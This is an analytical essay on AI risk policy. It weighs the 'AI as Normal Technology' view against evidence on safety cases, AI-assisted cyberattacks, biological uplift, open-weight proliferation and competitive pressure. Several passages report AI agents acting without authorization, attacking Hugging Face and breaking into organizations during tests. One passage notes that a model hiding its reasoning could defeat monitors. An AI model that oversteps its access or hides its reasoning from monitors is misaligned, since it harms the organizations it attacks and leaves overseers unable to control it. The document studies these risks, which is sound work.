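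OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misaligned behavior and monitoring an additional layer, which reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities. In practice, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and cuts the training systems off from the internet. It relies more on alignment after release, because a useful agent needs access to things it could damage. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. This is a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that trust should be earned in stages, except that OpenAI now treats the first stage as dangerous too.

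Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an agent that pays invoices, a developer could cite both its behavior in tests and the limits on what it can do. The definition partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the same model would need a different argument in a hospital.

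*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to justify building or deploying their most advanced systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because models are harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants and can behave in new ways as they become more capable.

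Six weeks later, OpenAI said that every research job involving agents must have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central system can also stop any such job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI both writes and approves the safety cases, so it is hard to know how demanding they are. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2024 that outsiders lead red teaming, because developers have little reason to look for misuse they can't prevent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

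A safety case with several layers is convincing only if the layers fail for different reasons. If tests and monitors each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. But if both rely on the model's chain of thought, a model that learns to hide its reasoning could defeat both, and the combined failure rate could be close to 10 percent. Cutting a model off from the internet can work even if the model hides its reasoning, but only if engineers leave no gaps.

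## Catastrophic harms that do not wait for wide adoption

Safety cases help when a developer controls a model and wants to keep it safe. They offer less protection against malicious people who can get hold of a capable model, and such people can act much sooner than a firm can reorganize.

AI raises a country's productivity only after millions of people have learned to use it well, but a catastrophe might take just one of them. Suppose 1,000 people have access to an AI system that would let them cause a disaster, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

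1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

A 63 percent chance of disaster every year would be intolerable, even though the 1,000 users creating that risk would be far too few to affect the economic statistics. An AI system that acts without authorization, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, can also cause harm before it is widely adopted.

In their reply to Derek Thompson, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, favors defenders if they usually find and fix the flaws first. The balance can differ from one field to another, so evidence about hacking is of little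 use in judging the risk from biological weapons.

### What AI adds to a cyberattack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had misused its coding agent, Claude Code (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). It believes the Chinese state sponsored them. According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If people do only the remaining 10 to 20 percent, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations.

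The figures come from Anthropic, and the AI's share of the work does not measure the damage. A state-sponsored group could probably have attacked these targets without AI. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI extends what skilled hackers can do than that it turns amateurs into skilled hackers.

To test what models can do without human help, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, gives a model access, and tells it to take control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

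A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, two equally capable versions could differ by at least as much as these two did about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, so it probably was more capable.

Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized the models for setting off alarms. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table includes run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and omits one run that an infrastructure problem cut short.

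| Model | Simulation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

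GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on this network, so we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate there is at least 78 percent. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

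These results may not carry over to a real company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

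OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that hackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra therefore seems most dangerous to organizations with ordinary or poor security.

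### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have already used AI agents against such organizations. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations in which attackers used software that lets AI models operate ordinary hacking tools. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, notes that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches, so outsiders can't judge the scale.

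One of these programs, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026 as free software that its creator said was only for authorized security tests. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI notice described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI found that ARTEX let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that some attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

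Many firms also try new software within a month, but a few early adopters hardly affect the economy. A few early users of ARTEX, however, stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised a cloud backup service, which gave them a way into more than 2,250 customer accounts. Most of the ARTEX systems the FBI examined ran on Chinese models, often cheap ones, so attackers did not need the most capable AI.

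These attacks did serious harm, but they were not catastrophes. In November 2026, an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said it appeared to have involved AI, though investigators had not published a forensic finding. Benefit and pension payments continued as normal, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

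CISA and the NCSC agree that the attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness, but did so faster and against more targets. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that ordinary defenses work against AI-assisted attacks. It also means many organizations lacked those defenses.

### The case for defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has absorbed a similar change before. Fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders had better access to their own systems and could look for flaws before anyone attacked. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that Google has improved its fuzzing of open-source software by combining it with language models.

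AISI tried something similar on its own research platform. For two weeks, its staff used frontier models to search a test version for configuration mistakes, and AISI says they found and fixed several real problems. This is encouraging, but AISI employs security experts who could understand the findings and act on them immediately. A small town's government might receive the same list and have nobody to fix the problems.

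Fuzzers are also an imperfect precedent. A fuzzer can reveal a flaw, but turning that flaw into an attack usually takes further skilled work, which limits what an amateur can do with the tool. AI can now do much of that work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and it did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol.

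Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and want governments to help them find and fix their weaknesses.

### Fixing systems takes time

AI's help with defense has to reach thousands of separate organizations. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the developer has to write a fix and every customer has to install it. A hospital may have to find a time when its staff can do without the system, then check that old medical equipment still works. Defense therefore depends on diffusion, and the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI's economic effects can also leave organizations open to attack.

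A simple model shows why faster attackers make these delays more dangerous. Suppose that in every period of h days, half of the organizations that still have a flaw install the fix. After t days, the share that remain exposed is

2^(−t/h)

If 1,000 hospitals use the same program and h is 30 days, 250 of them are still exposed after 60 days. If attackers need 60 days to develop a working attack, the other 750 are safe. If AI lets attackers develop it in one day, 977 hospitals are still exposed. To reduce that number to 250, half of the remaining hospitals would have to install the fix every 12 hours.

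The numbers are only an illustration, but the NCSC recommends a similar pace. According to Help Net Security, it now tells organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. That would be hard for an organization with one part-time technician, and impossible with old equipment whose manufacturer no longer provides fixes. The NCSC wants organizations to replace such equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

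Detecting an attack doesn't help much if people respond too slowly. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while deciding to shut down an important system can still take an hour. He also argues that small organizations have lost the protection they had when skilled hackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. An AI agent can now examine an obscure organization's old websites and forgotten accounts with little effort.

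Defenders have some ways to shorten the delay. A cloud company can fix its software once for all its customers, who don't have to install anything. But a single breach of such a company can also expose thousands of customers, as the attack on the backup service shows. An organization can also reduce its risk before anyone finds a flaw by disconnecting services it doesn't need and limiting what each account can do.

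Defenders may also get the best models before most attackers do. The NCSC's Haigh estimates a head start of four to six months, based on how far open-weight models trail the frontier, and expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. AISI's tests in 2025 found a lag of six to ten months. A software company could find and fix many flaws in half a year, but its customers would also have to install the fixes in that time.

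For cyberattacks, slow diffusion is partly a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence. They may be right that defenders will eventually benefit more from AI, as they did from fuzzers. But the danger is greatest before then, while attackers already have the new tools and many organizations haven't fixed their weaknesses. How much damage attackers could do in that period depends on whether they can shut down something essential, such as a power grid, for long enough to threaten many lives, which none of AISI's simulations tests.

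### Biological weapons

A biological attack also requires physical work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider harder than getting the information. An attacker needs materials, specialized equipment, and tacit knowledge. Someone without that knowledge can follow written instructions correctly and still fail. The need for tacit knowledge slows attackers as well as firms, which in this case benefits society.

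Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps with this work in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher. At the upper end, AI would nearly double the novices' success rate. The result is evidence against the fear that a chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent laboratory worker, but a smaller increase could still matter if many people tried. The models tested were more than a year old by late 2026, and the trial did not test whether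 someone could obtain dangerous materials without being noticed.

AI's help to skilled people is a separate concern. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody can confirm the assessment by watching a real weapons program use the model.

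The trial and Anthropic's assessment are consistent because novices and well-resourced groups face different obstacles. A novice who gets good advice still lacks a laboratory and the skill to use it. A well-resourced group may have both, and could use AI on scientific problems its own staff can't solve. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor rely on therefore protect least against the people who could already do the most harm. There are far fewer such groups than novices, but the calculation for 1,000 potential attackers shows that even a small number can matter if each has access to something dangerous enough.

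AI can help defenders too, for example by improving the systems that check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. It would help more slowly once an outbreak had begun, because although AI might design a vaccine in days, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. An attacker would also need time to produce a pathogen, but could do so in secret before defenders knew they had to start.

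## Resilience and nonproliferation

A government that fears AI-assisted attacks can try to limit who obtains powerful AI, a strategy Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. It might restrict exports of advanced chips, require licenses to build or distribute models, or ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It can also build resilience, so that attacks do less harm and people recover sooner, regardless of who has the technology. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience and, with few exceptions, reject nonproliferation.

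They take their idea of resilience from *Resilience*, by the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017). It describes four approaches to governing a new technology and gives an example of where each should be the main one.

| Approach | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Regulators estimate the risk in advance and reduce it to an acceptable level | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Regulators restrict the technology until someone shows that it is safe | Making a flu virus more contagious |
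| Liability | Courts make those responsible pay for harm that has occurred | A crash involving a self-driving car |
| Resilience | People prepare to notice harm early, limit it and recover from it | Artificial intelligence |

Marchant and Stevens chose resilience for AI because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". They recommended watching for early signs of harm and building in "kill switches". But they also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Two of their examples now overlap, because an AI model might help someone modify a virus. A kill switch also requires control over the model, and nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model.

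Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, for example by supporting a free press.
- Building the knowledge and institutions that other defenses need, for example by bringing more technical experts into government.
- Preparing for harm in ways that help whatever AI turns out to be, for example with early warning systems.
- Spreading AI and authority over it widely, for example by encouraging open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control.

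"AI as Normal Technology" recommends "cautiously" pursuing policies that spread AI and being ready to change course. A government can reverse some of these policies, such as dividing authority among several regulators, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model, because the developer has no way to take back copies that people have downloaded.

### Why restrictions might fail

The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of building them keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

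Falling costs matter because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Similarly, governments trying to keep a fixed level of AI capability out of reach would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

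Narayanan and Kapoor also warn of single points of failure. If most applications rely on the same few models, a flaw in one exposes them all, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a government relies on keeping a model secret, it may have no other defense when someone steals it. The risk of theft is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone. The Windows comparison is a weaker argument against short delays, because a market can come to depend on a few products without any restrictions, as it did with Windows.

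### Why delay might be worth the cost

A restriction can be useful even if it eventually fails, because it gives defenders time to prepare. It also reduces the number of people who could cause a disaster in the meantime. In the earlier example, 1,000 people with access to a dangerous system created a 63 percent chance of disaster each year. With 50 people, the chance is 5 percent, even if they are no more trustworthy than the rest.

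Resilience also depends on surviving the harm and learning from it. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but deaths in a pandemic are irreversible, and society could not recover at all if AI systems permanently escaped human control.

A developer that withholds a safe model can still release it a month later, and the public loses a month of benefits. But it can't correct the mistake of publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It also can't monitor or ban users, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, and users can remove many of the safeguards. This is a strong argument for testing models before open release, though not for withholding them forever.

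### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026, Thompson praised "AI as Normal Technology" as one of the best pieces of writing on AI, then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" He argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous capabilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, by defining an "extraordinary" intervention, which Thompson had not done. They named three features. The intervention is precautionary, meaning it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention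 has, the stronger its justification must be.

By this standard, some of their own proposals are slightly extraordinary. They want companies to improve their screening of synthetic DNA orders, which is precautionary and burdens biologists who mean no harm. The marks are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for ruling any out. A law that delayed open-weight releases by six months would have two of the marks, but not the third if a legislature passed it in the usual way.

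Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly that restrictions would keep growing. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The two ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers' travel. The question is reasonable, but supporters can answer it, for instance by proposing a fixed delay for models that fail a specific test.

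They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience and call the American record "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local authorities to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies.

This admission weakens their case, because a fair comparison is between the defenses governments will actually fund and the restrictions they can enforce, not between a well-funded resilience program and a badly enforced ban. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that neglecting resilience now will force governments into harsher and less effective measures later.

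### How long a lead lasts

The delay a restriction can provide depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that, on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

In July, AISI published results for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short hacking tasks, they matched closed models released four and five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives this simulation less weight because AISI has many short tasks but few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

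According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on a different measure of hacking ability in October. The lag may therefore be longer for hacking than for general capability, but all of the measured lags are well under a year.

These short lags have not settled the argument over American chip export controls on China, partly because people disagree about what the controls are for. Narayanan and Kapoor call them a modest intervention that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Toner agrees that they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but thinks they can limit who builds the huge computing clusters that train the most advanced models. Companies that want to sell chips abroad often say that China would otherwise supply the same customers, a claim Toner told 80,000 Hours was "totally disconnected" from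 what China could do. The success of GLM-5.2 suggests that the controls haven't kept hacking capabilities scarce, though nobody knows how large the gap would be without them.

### Restricted release and Project Glasswing

AI companies can restrict access to their own models without waiting for a law. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI later limited access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organizations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily, publishing its weights after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners.

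Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of a defender using such a head start. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Access to Mythos doesn't explain the whole increase, since Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports.

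Other projects moved much more slowly. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In an early update, Anthropic reported that the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to fix them.

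After five months, people had fixed only 202 of the project's findings, or 0.8 percent, according to the security company VulnCheck. Fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The figure makes the project look worse than it was because many findings were minor or unchecked, but it shows that people could not check and fix flaws nearly as fast as the model could find them. Anthropic has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

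In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about this, restricting Mythos gave defenders less time than the lag suggests.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders who don't qualify for access. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because a technology company has engineers who can put a downloaded model to use and most hospitals don't.

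### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a program that many hospitals use, and attackers will be able to find it with an open-weight model L days later. The developer needs d days to check the finding and write a fix. After that, as in the earlier example of hospitals, the number still exposed halves every h days. If d is less than L, the share of hospitals that are safe before attackers get the model is

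1 − 2^(−(L − d)/h)

If the developer needs 60 days, the results are as follows.

| Lead | Half install the fix every 30 days | Half install it every 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | 75% | 29% |
| 7 months (210 days) | 97% | 58% |

With a four-month lead, 750 of 1,000 hospitals are safe if they install fixes at the faster speed, and about 290 are safe at the slower one. Three more months would protect another 290 or so of the slow hospitals, but teaching them to install fixes at the faster speed would protect about 460 more. In this example resilience protects more hospitals than extra delay, although the slow hospitals benefit from both. If the developer needs more than four months to write the fix, no hospitals are safe at either speed, and most of the Glasswing findings were still unfixed after five months.

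A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An organization that installs updates slowly may therefore be in more danger once a fix is published. A longer lead for closed models doesn't reduce this danger, because GLM-5.3 is already available to anyone.

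### Using restriction to buy time

Bernardi and colleagues argue for combining resilience and nonproliferation. They use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Such measures can work at three stages. In the case of attacks on a power grid, for example, governments can deter hackers by prosecuting them across borders, grid operators can fix flaws so that attacks fail, and hospitals can install backup power in case an attack succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, because it gives everyone else more time to adapt.

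Toner's "adaptation buffer" starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying open releases for a limited period, or by forecasting capabilities better so that defenders start sooner. In practice this is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they accept that testing models before release could give defenders valuable time.

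The disagreement is sharper for biological weapons. Toner's examples of useful preparation include a universal flu vaccine, which scientists are unlikely to finish within four months. A buffer of several years would require governments to block many open releases, and Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor all warn that enforcement would get harder every year. A narrower option is for developers to remove dangerous knowledge of viruses from their models before release. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as nonproliferation too, and Bernardi and colleagues note that it could hinder students and scientists. But the case for precaution is strongest here, because the harm could be irreversible and most users would lose very little.

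Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have often adapted to new weapons and tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

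## Whether competition and military pressure force fast deployment

Delaying a dangerous model gives defenders time, but a company or government will only do it if it can accept others getting ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that institutions are free to act would be false if every institution that chose to delay lost out to its competitors. Scholars have argued for decades about a broader version of this question, known as technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt.

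### From the bicycle to the arms race

Sociologists of technology reject determinism because they think people's choices shape what gets built. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) starts from a rule in the sociology of science that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. For technology, this means a historian can't explain a machine's success by saying it worked, because people disagree about what counts as working.

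Their best-known example is the bicycle. The early riders of high-wheeled bicycles were mostly well-off young men who rode for sport and wanted speed, according to *The Social Construction*, university course notes from UMSL. Women and older men thought the high wheel was dangerous, and many people considered it improper for women to ride one. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* reports that over 19 years, bicycle makers settled on low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tires. Women, older men and racing cyclists all influenced the result.

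Air tires were introduced to reduce vibration on low-wheeled bicycles, and racers adopted them because they turned out to be faster. After that, racers could still choose solid tires, but they would lose to those using air tires.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, generalized this point in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He argued that both sides can be right at different scales. Anyone who studies one workshop or one decade sees people making choices. Over longer periods and across many countries, economic and military competition tends to eliminate the choices that leave a society poorer or weaker. Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most foreign trade and technology for over two centuries. American warships that Japan could not match arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways and a modern navy.

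The speed of this selection matters. Suppose careful firms produce 90 percent of an industry's output, nine times as much as careless ones, and their caution shrinks this ratio by 10 percent a year. The careless firms catch up after about 21 years. If the ratio shrinks by 30 percent a year, they catch up in about six. If a regulator makes carelessness more expensive than caution, the ratio grows instead.

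In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object especially to the idea that AI itself is an agent that determines its own future. Dafoe's mechanism requires only that people compete, so this objection doesn't answer him. They respond to him in their account of arms races, arguing that competition is real but differs between industries, and that governments can change its terms.

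In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganize relations among people by simplifying. For example, when Chicago traders sorted grain into grades in the 19th century, buyers no longer had to inspect every load. But grain elevator owners could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to reach the higher grade, and the farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI's simplifications to cause similar fights over who gains.

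In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that the debate between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor centers on "speed and shoggoths". Shoggoths, monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, here stand for superintelligent AI with its own agenda. Farrell and Shalizi agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that large models are not developing into such agents, but they decline to predict how fast society will change.

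Their work also gives a reason to doubt that the fastest adopter wins. In Maoist China, provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central government took grain that people needed, and more than 30 million starved. Officials who rely on AI summaries could be similarly misinformed, especially if the developer has trained the model to avoid awkward subjects, as Chinese developers have with the Tiananmen Square massacre. Dafoe's mechanism favors fast adoption in the long run only if adoption makes an organization stronger. But in the short run, a general who believes the enemy gains from AI is under the same pressure to adopt it whether or not he is right.

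### How earlier safety races ended

Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI arms race" to mean a race in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight, and careful ones lose out. They say such races to the bottom have been extremely common, citing steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. Customers could not tell how safe a product was, and workers could not easily judge the safety of a workplace, so companies that cut corners saved money while other people bore the harm. The races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of that harm, through inspections, liability or labels that told customers what they were buying.

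History supports the claim that governments can end a race, but they took decades to do it. Regular steamboat service began on the Hudson River in 1807, and boilers soon began to explode. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 but did not pass an effective one, with federal inspectors and licensed engineers, until 1852. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and the federal government began regulating civil aviation in 1926, partly because the industry wanted regulation to reassure passengers. In each case, one government had authority over most of the competitors that mattered, whereas no government has that authority over AI companies in both America and China.

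The effect of regulation on a single company can be written as a condition. Suppose a one-month pause would avoid an accident with probability p, the accident would do damage D, and the company would have to pay a fraction f of it. If the company loses V by falling behind, then pausing pays when

f × p × D > V

Suppose deploying an AI system carries a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, for an expected damage of $1 billion. A company that would pay only a tenth of the damage saves an expected $100 million by pausing. If pausing costs it $500 million because it falls behind competitors, it will deploy anyway, even though the expected damage to everyone is twice that loss. The company would pause if it were liable for all the damage, or if an agreement made its competitors pause too and that cut its loss from pausing to $50 million.

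Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media has gone differently. TikTok's success pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow to respond, and researchers still disagree about the harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media and others to resemble transportation.

They also say they worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications, although the incidents that alarmed AI companies in 2026 happened during training and testing.

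### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This looks very much like Dafoe's mechanism, since a company that presents itself as unusually careful made pausing depend on its competitors' progress. But companies also often blame competitors for decisions that make them money. The episode is better evidence that voluntary promises are fragile than that Anthropic had no choice.

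Six months later, both leading companies did stop some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

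These pauses refute the simplest version of the argument that competition leaves no choice. OpenAI gave up a product launch while its competitors kept working. However, all the pauses came after incidents, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing and expensive. In the condition above, p and f were both unusually high. The pauses were also short or limited. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute had published tests of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. No leading company is yet known to have stopped for long enough to lose its position.

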